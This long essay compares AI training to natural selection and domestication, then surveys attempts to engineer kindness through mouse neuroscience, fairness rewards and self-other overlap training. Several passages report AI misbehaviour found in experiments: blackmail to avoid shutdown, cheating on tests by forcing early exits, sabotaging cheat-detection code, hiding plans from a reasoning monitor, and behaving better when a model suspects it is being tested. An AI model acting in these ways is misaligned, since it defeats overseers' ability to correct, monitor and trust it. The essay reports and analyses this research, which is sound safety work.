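AI developers can choose which systems to develop further and check whether each generation is kinder than the last, which nobody did for human ancestors. If developers' choices matter more than competition, natural selection may be a poor guide to the agents that companies build.

### What each process changes

In blind selection, variants that leave more copies become more common, whatever made them successful, and nobody chooses the criterion. A breeder chooses which traits to favor, but she still works on whole animals. She picks the parents and waits to see what the young are like, and she can't directly change the part of a dog's brain that makes it bite.

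Training a language model is more direct. The network starts with random connections and works through an enormous amount of human text, one token at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is

*L* = −log *p*(the token that actually came next)

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave it 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Training then works out how a slight change in each connection *w* would affect the loss, and moves the connection a little way in the direction that lowers it:

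new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. A large network has hundreds of billions of connections, and each of them can get its own correction at every step. A whole animal life, by contrast, gives evolution little more than a count of surviving offspring.

Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. A common version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so training makes the successful attempt more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each of the others less likely with a weight of 0.25. This part of training most resembles selection, because it can strengthen only what the model already sometimes does.

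| | What counts as success | What changes | Who sets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | Surviving offspring | Which genes are common | Nobody |
| Deliberate breeding | Traits the breeder can observe | Which genes are common | The breeder |
| Training on text | Predicting the next token | Individual connections | Developers, partly by choosing the text |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own attempts | Individual connections | Developers |

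Developers can adjust a model's individual connections, so they have far more control than any breeder, but they can't control its motives directly. The corrections depend on the model's output, and different motives can lead to the same output, as with the two hunters who share meat.

### Hendrycks on competition between companies

Selection can also act on finished models, because companies and customers decide which ones to keep, copy and build on. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will probably produce selfish AI.

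He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different models, reuse data and code from old models in new ones, and drop models that don't sell. Alex Cloud and colleagues later found another way for models to resemble their predecessors. In 2025 they instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the numbers contained no reference to them.

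Hendrycks then asks which AIs would leave the most copies. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the rival's AI has every option the first has and some extra ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Companies that hand more decisions to such AIs will outcompete the rest, and others will copy them. He notes that people are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and he doesn't expect the pressures behind human altruism to help, because they would mostly favour cooperation among AIs.

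By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI's design at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't understand what a clerk is. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since an AI could put millions of people out of work and still be unwilling to injure any of them. His argument about deception and weak constraints is more worrying, because those traits could lead to serious harm.

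### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must therefore produce selfish systems. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders have usually killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, and that AI development is not blind.

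Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps, whereas AI engineers copy ideas from rivals and redesign whole systems at once. Most importantly, engineers can predict some effects of a change and select for what they want. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, but AI models qualify because people decide which ones to develop and release.

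A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could select AIs for killing. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that market competition would select for selfishness by accident. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that rival governments want powerful AI but have no use for AI that turns on its makers.

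The comparison with airlines is too reassuring. A plane crash is impossible to miss, and it kills the airline's own customers. An AI that quietly misled other people on its owner's behalf might never cause a scandal, and its owner would profit. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators can list the main ways a reactor fails but can't do the same for AI, and that engineers don't understand how their models work. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. Hendrycks's answer to the whole comparison is that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive. Competition would then act through human choice.

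Which side is right depends on how well developers can detect the traits they don't want. Suppose that deceptive products leave 20% more copies than honest ones in each generation, and that developers find and repair a fraction *f* of the deceptive ones. While deceptive products are rare, their number relative to honest ones is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − *f*) each generation. If developers catch more than one in six, deception dies out. If they catch only one in ten, it spreads until 40% of products are deceptive. Developers can therefore eliminate deception without catching every case, but products whose deception is harder to detect are repaired less often, so the checks favour better concealment.

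Both sides agree that if AIs copied themselves without human control, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and competition among them could well produce a drive for dominance. Boudry and Friederich suspect that very intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, but humans would have lost control in either case.

### The farm foxes

The best-known attempt to breed animals for friendliness towards people is the fox experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. His team started with about 130 silver foxes from fur farms. They offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. They bred only the tamest, typically fewer than a fifth of the females and about one male in twenty. They also limited the foxes' contact with people, so that any tameness would come from breeding rather than training.

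Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev died, reported in 1999 that by the tenth generation 18% of pups belonged to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and later reached 70 to 80%. The team bred another line for aggression. When researchers moved embryos between the lines, the pups grew up to behave like their genetic mothers.

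Many biologists concluded from the foxes' floppy ears and patchy coats that selection for tameness alone produces a whole set of traits, the "domestication syndrome". In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the foxes to farm stock and compared other domestic species. They concluded that researchers had overstated both the fox results and how widespread the syndrome is. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but objects that their criteria for a domestication trait are too strict.

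This dispute is mostly about the foxes' ears and coats, and their increased tameness is not in serious doubt. Their history still matters, because farm foxes that already lived near people were an easier starting point than wild ones. The foxes are a more encouraging precedent for benign AI than Muir's peaceful hens, since Belyaev selected directly for how animals treated humans. But domestication can leave older instincts in place. Boudry points out that dogs still sometimes bite, and that pigs will fight to avoid slaughter after thousands of years of breeding.

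### If the animal could fake it

A fox that licks an experimenter's hand doesn't know that this will get it a mate. It is unlikely to fake tameness for a lifetime, so a simple test of its behaviour is also good evidence of its temperament. An AI, however, might work out what its developers are selecting for. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

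Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would fake docility only if it were already selfish, so faking can't explain where selfishness comes from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. However, Charles Ofria's self-copying programs had no motives, yet they evolved to cheat his test because copying faster was an advantage outside it. Competition for customers could similarly create selection pressure on AI outside developers' tests. Ofria did notice and fix the problem, but his programs were far simpler than a language model.

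Some models have already adapted to oversight. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a coding agent that wrote out its reasoning, and penalised it when a monitor found plans to cheat in that reasoning. The agent learned to cheat without writing down its plans. The same year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases, but the model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. The researchers varied this belief and found that the model misbehaved less when it thought it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

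### A human lifetime as the better comparison

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who both worked on shard theory, think a person's upbringing is a better model for AI training than evolution is. Pope argues this in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), which is mainly about whether AI will make a sudden leap in ability, as humans did.

Pope argues that evolution wastes most of what animals learn. Each animal learns from scratch, its learning is lost when it dies, and the species' genes change only slightly each generation. At two brain updates a second, a person gets about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Humans advanced much faster once they could pass on what they had learned. Pope argues that AI developers can't get a comparable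 jump by preserving wasted learning, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run.

Pope draws a similar conclusion about values. People often treat ancient humans as a system that evolution trained and modern humans as the same system in use, and they see contraception as evidence that the system's goals failed to carry over. Pope replies that a modern person is a separate training run, with much the same genes as her ancestors but different experiences growing up. He argues that her behaviour therefore doesn't show what happens when one trained mind meets a new situation.

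If Pope is right, evolution's failure to make people care about leaving descendants is only weak evidence that AI training will fail, and its success in making people kind is only weak evidence that training will succeed. Turner would look instead at how people come to value things during their lives. Some people care deeply about animals that have no power over them, and something in those people's brains and experience must explain this, even if no one has found it yet.

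The comparison with a lifetime leaves out that a baby is born with social drives, while an AI gets whatever reward function its developers choose. Pope's account of culture may also apply to AI more closely than he suggests, because models now write some of the text that trains their successors. The owl experiment suggests that traits can spread this way without anyone noticing.

### Why Byrnes expects people to write the learning code

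Byrnes also compares an animal's lifetime to a single training run, and its genome to the code that programmers write, including the learning algorithm and the reward function. He expects people to write nearly all of that code for brain-like AI and to use outer-loop searches only for a few settings, such as the relative strengths of innate drives.

His main reason is that AI development already works this way. In 2019, researchers at Google used an evolutionary search to improve the transformer, the network design behind language models. By Byrnes's estimate, the search contributed 385 bits, about as much information as 48 characters of plain text. A trained network's connections can hold billions of bits, and the human-written code around them also contains far more than 385. He adds that if evolutionary search were the best way to build AI, the projects that relied on it most should have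 produced many of the impressive results, and they haven't. People are fairly good at designing learning algorithms, and testing thousands of them is slow and expensive.

Byrnes accepts that blind search would succeed first if writing the code by hand took centuries, but he expects that to take decades at most. Newer searches also tend to be less blind. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up part of the training of Google's models. That was an outer-loop search, but for more efficient code rather than for an agent's social drives.

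So companies do not build AI through the process in the hopeful argument, where social pressure shapes the drives of many generations of agents. Someone would have to set up that process on purpose, as in Kwa's plan.

### What language models take from human text

Language models learn social behaviour from human text rather than through evolution or childhood. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote that text, so its influence on the model is indirect. To predict human writing well, a model has to predict apologies, condolences, thanks and promises. It can then produce them, although it has never needed an ally or had a reputation to protect.

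Byrnes contrasts imitation by language models with imitation by humans. A teenager takes up skateboarding because she admires people who skateboard, so her imitation depends on a social drive. A language model needs no such drive, because training makes it write what it predicts a person would write. It can therefore reproduce much kind behaviour without the mechanisms that make people kind.

The imitation is good enough to affect what models do in simple games. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people in economic games and found it more generous and cooperative than the typical human player. This partly answers the outcome-space argument, since a model that starts from human text is much more likely to behave like a human than one that starts from random connections.

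But people also write about revenge, fraud and fighting to stay alive. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI did not need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. A model trained on human text may still act as if it had one. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed sixteen models in fictional companies, where some of them learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid shutdown, so the figure doesn't predict everyday behaviour. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models were copying human stories or reasoning that a shutdown would stop them from completing their tasks.

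### What happens when reinforcement learning rewards something else

Training on text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and later training changes which ones it uses. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado reported in 2025 that GPT-4o shared its points in 96% of trials of a game similar to the social dilemmas described earlier. OpenAI's o1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, shared in only 20%. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step also made it less cooperative, so the reasoning itself probably accounts for part of the difference. Piccinini and Schulz argued that animals benefit from a direct desire to help because calculation is difficult, and in this game the model that was better able to calculate was less generous.

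Rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can also encourage others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then training it on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make the test program quit early, which looked like a pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do things it hadn't been trained to do. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about deceiving its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

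Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked much better. It cheated as much as before, but most of its other bad behaviour disappeared.

That result suggests the cheating itself mattered less than what it implied about the model. In human writing, people who cheat when they shouldn't often lie and betray others too, so a model rewarded for cheating may come to behave like that sort of person in general. An earlier experiment fits this explanation. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to praise tyrants and give dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. The effect was largely absent when the user in the examples had asked for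 insecure code for a computer security class.

Text-trained models therefore seem to learn some traits together, as biologists once thought floppy ears came with tameness. Developers can use this to encourage many good traits at once, but a single badly designed reward can also damage unrelated behaviour. MacDiarmid's team had taught the model about the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training would go wrong.

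### What customers reward

Markets also put pressure on models. In the experiments by El and Zou and by Ying and colleagues, described earlier, competition for sales or contracts made models more deceptive, but the customers were simulated buyers or other agents.

Real customers have had a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them even when they described harmful plans. The company withdrew it within days. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a trial seemed to like it.

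This episode supports both sides of the dispute about domestication. Developers noticed an unwanted trait and removed it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But customers' approval had favoured the trait, and the company had put that approval ahead of its testers' doubts, which is what Hendrycks would expect. The trait was also easy to notice because users posted examples of the flattery online.

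When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Some said they had lost a friend. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that AIs that won people's affection would be harder to get rid of, whether or not they deserved it.

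## Whether the mechanisms can be found and made to work in machines

Companies don't evolve the social drives of their AI systems, so to give a machine drives like those behind human kindness, a designer would have to know what the drives are and how to write them in code. Neuroscientists have located parts of a few social drives in mice, and AI researchers have tried simple versions of guilt, envy and empathy in software.

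### Circuits for care in mice

Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, while females and experienced fathers look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that became active in both sexes during parental care. Destroying these neurons made both males and females much worse parents. When the team made the neurons sensitive to light in virgin males and switched them on through an optical fibre, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead.

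Other neurons suppress parental care. Anita Autry, Dulac and colleagues reported in 2021 that a separate group of neurons in the hypothalamus became active when mice attacked pups. Silencing these neurons made virgin males less aggressive towards pups, and activating them made females neglect pups.

Mice also comfort other adults. Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found in 2021 that a mouse grooms a companion more after the companion has been stressed, and that the grooming calms the companion. The smell of a distressed mouse was enough to prompt grooming. Neurons in the medial amygdala responded differently to stressed and calm companions, and activating one type, which connects to the medial preoptic area, made mice groom their companions.

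In 2025 Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues described a drive for company that rises and falls much as hunger does. One group of neurons in the preoptic area was active while a mouse was alone, and another when it rejoined its companions. Touch was essential, as mice behind a divider that let them see, hear and smell their companions still behaved afterwards as if they had been alone.

These experiments are strong evidence that small, innate circuits control some social behaviour, because the researchers changed the behaviour by switching neurons on and off. This supports Byrnes's view that a steering part of the brain supplies social drives. But a mouse might groom a companion out of an urge to groom, without any concern for the companion. The triggers are also much simpler than human ones. A person can feel sorry for a friend after reading one sentence in a letter, and none of these experiments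 traced how learned ideas, like those needed to understand the letter, could reach an innate circuit. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, and practically none that directly ask what its innate rewards are.

### Shared pain in people

Researchers can't destroy neurons in healthy people, so they mostly rely on brain scans. In 2004, Tania Singer found that some of the same brain regions respond to one's own pain and a partner's. This finding is hard to interpret because each point in a scan averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so two responses in the same place may come from different cells.

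Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2015. They gave volunteers a dummy pill and told them it was a painkiller. The pill reduced both the volunteers' own pain and their empathy for someone else receiving painful shocks. A drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers undid both effects. The brain therefore seems to use some of the same mechanisms for a person's own pain and for empathy with someone else's.

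The brain doesn't simply replay pain when we see it in someone else. In 2016 Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and colleagues applied heat to people's arms and also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. One pattern of brain activity tracked people's own pain and another tracked their response to the pictures, but neither pattern tracked both.

A shared response can also weaken when someone dislikes the person in pain. In a 2006 study by Singer and colleagues, volunteers played a money game with two actors, one of whom played unfairly, and then watched both receive painful stimulation. Men's brains responded much less to the unfair player's pain. Regions associated with reward responded instead, and more strongly in men who wanted revenge. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the brain has a setting that ranges from friend to enemy, but the study couldn't locate the neurons responsible.

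Studies of unusually kind and unusually callous people give some reason to think that having similar brain responses to one's own and other people's experiences matters for kindness. In 2018, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 25 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 27 who had not. The donors' responses to their own pain and a stranger's overlapped more in the anterior insula, a region involved in feeling pain and empathy. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues showed male offenders with psychopathy videos of hands hurting or caressing each other. These shared responses were weaker in the offenders than in other men, but the difference shrank greatly when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders seemed able to share feelings but not inclined to. An engineer who gave a machine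 this ability would also have to make sure that the machine used it without prompting.

### Guilt and envy as numbers

Designers can write a social motive into a reward function without knowing how the brain produces it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people care about fairness. If player *i* is one of *N* players and earns *r*ᵢ, its reward is

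*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The number α sets how much the agent dislikes earning less than others, a simple kind of envy. The number β sets how much it dislikes earning more, a simple kind of guilt. The researchers got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one of five players has 10 apples and the other four have 6 each. Guilt of this strength takes only 0.2 from the leader's reward, while envy takes 5 from each of the others.

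The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games that Wang and colleagues later used to evolve social rewards. Because players earn apples at different times, the agents compared running totals in which older apples counted for less. Agents without guilt or envy failed to cooperate well in either game.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain in the group's total, if the whole group has it | Small gain |
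| Envy | No gain | Much larger gain, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent could quickly reduce its guilt by clearing waste, which produced apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, envious agents fined players who picked too fast, which protected the orchard, although the fines used up much of what the group gained. Both motives worked as an early warning. An envious agent, for example, reacts to overpicking at once, although most of the damage comes later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the feelings, the benefit disappeared.

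They also put pairs of agents in separate rooms with a button. Guilty agents gave apples away even when they could only lose by it. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing.

Hand-written social rewards can therefore change behaviour in roughly the way a designer intends. But these rewards depend on how an agent's earnings compare with others', not on how well the others are doing. If everyone starved equally, neither guilt nor envy would affect the agent's reward. These agents also received exact figures for one another's earnings, as did those in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

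In 2019 Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman tested an approach closer to the golden rule. Their agent estimated how good it would be for itself to be in another agent's position, and this estimate became part of its reward. The approach works badly when the two agents have different goals, and the designers had to program the change of position by hand.

### Making the self and others look alike

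Language models already represent people in some way, so designers might be able to change those representations instead of writing new ones. In *Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu (2024) presented this as a neglected approach to alignment. A model has high self-other overlap if its internal activity is similar when it deals with itself and when it deals with someone else.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the approach at the technology company AE Studio. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, Bob plans to steal an object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. In the other, the model plans to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. The researchers recorded the activity at one layer of the network for each sentence and trained the model to reduce

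*D* = the average of (*a*_self − *a*_other)²

where *a*_self and *a*_other are matching numbers from the two recordings. If two of these numbers are 2 and 5 for the first recording and 4 and 4 for the second, *D* is 2.5. If training moves the second pair to 3 and 4.5, *D* falls to about 0.6.

In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with a cheap object. The researchers also changed the wording in seven ways and wrote two new stories, about an escape room and a treasure hunt.

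| Share of deceptive answers, before and after training | Mistral, 7 billion connections | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Burglar, seven rewordings (average) | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

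Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. The training barely changed scores on a general test of ability, with the two larger models losing less than half a point out of ten. All three models could still usually say where Bob would look for an object that had been moved since he last saw it, although the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

The drop in deception is large, and in the two bigger models it carried over to stories that the training sentences did not describe. The starting rate of deception is less certain and may depend a good deal on the exact set-up. An earlier workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral.

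It is also unclear how much of the change came from overlap. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 percentage points, but the researchers' first measure of overlap across the network did not change. They found an increase only in a different set of layers. A sample answer on AE Studio's page about the work raises a further doubt, because the trained model answered honestly but still described a trick in its explanation. It told Bob the right room and then added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others."

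The researchers ran a second experiment with two simple moving agents. The blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and the red agent could only follow it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. When they added overlap training and kept this reward in place, the blue agent began to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

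The "self" recordings, though, came from moments when the red agent was out of sight, and the "other" recordings came from the same moments with the red agent placed in view. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as if it were alone. Such an agent won't set traps, but it won't help anyone either. The formula for *D* has a similar gap, because *D* falls just as much if a model comes to treat itself the way it treated Bob.

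### Objections and replies

If someone asks an AI to make her a sandwich, the AI shouldn't make one for itself. A helpful machine has to distinguish what it wants from what she wants, and what it knows from what she knows, so too much overlap would make it useless. One critic thinks this problem is serious enough to defeat the proposal. Carauleanu and colleagues reply that training can include a penalty for losing useful distinctions, as it did for the moving agents, and point to the test about where Bob would look. Their reply addresses the worry about ability better than the worry about kindness. Designers would still have to decide which distinctions a kind agent needs and which make it selfish, and a single measure of difference at one layer can't separate the two kinds.

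Byrnes's objection to Millidge applies here too, because ordinary learning might correct the overlap as a mistaken prediction. Carauleanu accepts this pressure to unlearn overlap but expects other pressures to outweigh it. One tentative suggestion is that people tolerate small mistaken predictions when little is at stake. If so, overlap would be weakest when the stakes are high, which is when humans would most need an AI to have it.

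A capable AI might also notice that it is distinct from people and decide to remove the effect of the training. Defenders answer that this objection applies to any way of aligning a machine that can change itself. They think the method's main advantage is that it focuses on what happens inside the model, since a scheming AI could satisfy a reward for good behaviour just by acting well. This advantage is real but unproven. The researchers list models trained to hide their intentions as a subject for future work, and Carauleanu and colleagues say on AE Studio's website that they do not claim their findings apply to all forms of deception.

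Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. They worked on an earlier step, recognising that something is an agent. Their system observed a small grid on which one figure walked purposefully to a corner while another moved at random. It started with the network of an agent that had learned a different game, collecting food. It then tried to predict each change on the grid as the action of a similar agent with different aims. The random figure's moves didn't fit these predictions. After 35 rounds, the system's imitation of the purposeful figure played almost as well as the figure itself.

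This might substitute for the brain's innate detectors for people. But working out what people are trying to do isn't enough for kindness, since a con artist needs to do it too. Kuhn and colleagues plan to have their system combine the aims it infers with its own, but so far it only infers them, and only with one real agent present.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about blurring a model's sense of itself. It concerns models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, as GPT-4o did after learning to write insecure code. When researchers also gave a model randomised training about which texts it had written, the bad behaviour could get worse. This suggests that anyone who uses the overlap method should check for side effects well outside the training examples. It doesn't refute the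 method, because recognising one's own writing is different from valuing oneself above others.

### Taking out the bad parts

The evidence is mixed on whether designers could leave the worst human social instincts out of a machine. In mice, different neurons promote caring for pups and attacking them, which is encouraging. But in 2014 Weizhe Hong, Dong-Wook Kim and David Anderson found that strong stimulation of one group of neurons in the medial amygdala made male mice attack, while weaker stimulation of the same group could make them groom another mouse. Deleting that group to prevent violence would also remove some gentle behaviour. Similarly, in the apple games, the envy that saved the orchard in Harvest also made agents destroy a neighbour's apples for no gain.

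Byrnes thinks the easy way to leave out spite would be to fix the friend-to-enemy setting at the friendly end. He isn't worried that such a machine would fail to stand up to bullies, since it could do so out of sympathy for their victims.

### Copies that leave something out

Byrnes doubts that researchers will copy the human instincts completely, and a study of people with brain injuries illustrates why that matters. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion. The patients answered many moral questions much as other people did, but they were far more willing to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several others. A machine missing some of the human instincts might likewise pass most tests and then make a shocking choice in a rare kind of situation.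 A powerful machine would also act on its own judgements, whereas the patients only gave answers on paper.

### Drives built for bodies and childhoods

Even a perfect copy of the mechanism might not work properly in a machine. The lonely mice needed touch, which a program cannot feel. A designer could replace touch with some other signal, such as conversation, but could not use an animal to check whether the new version worked.

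A machine might also grow up at a very different speed. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI could run a thousand times faster than a person, though he stresses that the true figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, twenty years of experience would take about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with real people, one after another, those conversations alone would take thirty weeks. Byrnes warns that developers who raised their machine in a family could fall behind those who had persuaded themselves this was unnecessary. He suggests that a machine could learn mostly from sped-up videos, labelled with which people it should admire, but he doesn't know whether that would be enough.

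Greater intelligence might also change the drives. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and kind. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories, was also brilliant but, in Byrnes's view, not a good person at all. Even if there were a clear link in humans, Byrnes would not be confident that it held for a mind far outside the human range.

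Another worry is that a machine that wants people to feel good and also respects their norms could shift those norms a little each year until people accepted being drugged, without ever drugging anyone against the norms of the day. Byrnes, who has argued both sides, says that human culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a single far-sighted machine might notice the drift and disapprove. He concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could well occur in practice if the drives are badly balanced.

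### Competition against the kind version

Even if designers overcame all of this, someone else could copy their machine and turn the sympathy down. Byrnes expects selfish machines to outcompete generous ones, as Hendrycks expects for AI in general. The guilty agents in the apple games were easy to exploit and did well only when the whole group shared their guilt. A company that released considerate agents into a market full of ruthless ones might find them exploited in the same way.

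Byrnes gives no probability for any of these difficulties, but he thinks that if someone discovered how to build brain-like AI while rivals were close behind, the outcome would probably be human extinction.

### Compared with running selection again

The outcome-space argument applies to copying as well as to selection. A designer who writes a social reward must choose whose feelings count, how strongly they count, and how quickly the agent forgives, and most combinations of these choices may be bad. Copying starts from a design known to make some people kind, but each part that is missing or replaced moves the machine further from that design.

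Designers who copy the mechanisms do have a better chance of correcting their mistakes. In the earlier calculation, a benign agent needed ten details, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being close enough, so the chance of getting all ten right was 11%. If designers can inspect the part of the machine that sets its goals and repair half of the faulty details, each detail has a 0.9 chance and the chance of getting all ten right rises to 35%. If they can repair nine faults in ten, it rises to 82%. A search that evolves whole agents may not allow such repairs, because nobody may know where in the agent to look.

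The comparison is less one-sided if a search can vary only a reward function that people can read. Wang and colleagues evolved just fourteen numbers and could see from them how their agents responded to one another's earnings. Designers could also write the kinds of reward by hand and use a search to set their strengths, as Byrnes expects for brain-like AI.

Reading the reward function still does not, by itself, show what the agent has come to want. Repairs also depend on recognising a fault, so the 82% would not apply to faults that appear only when the machine has enough power to do as it likes. Someone who understood the drives might predict some of these faults, as Byrnes did when he warned against sympathy without approval reward.
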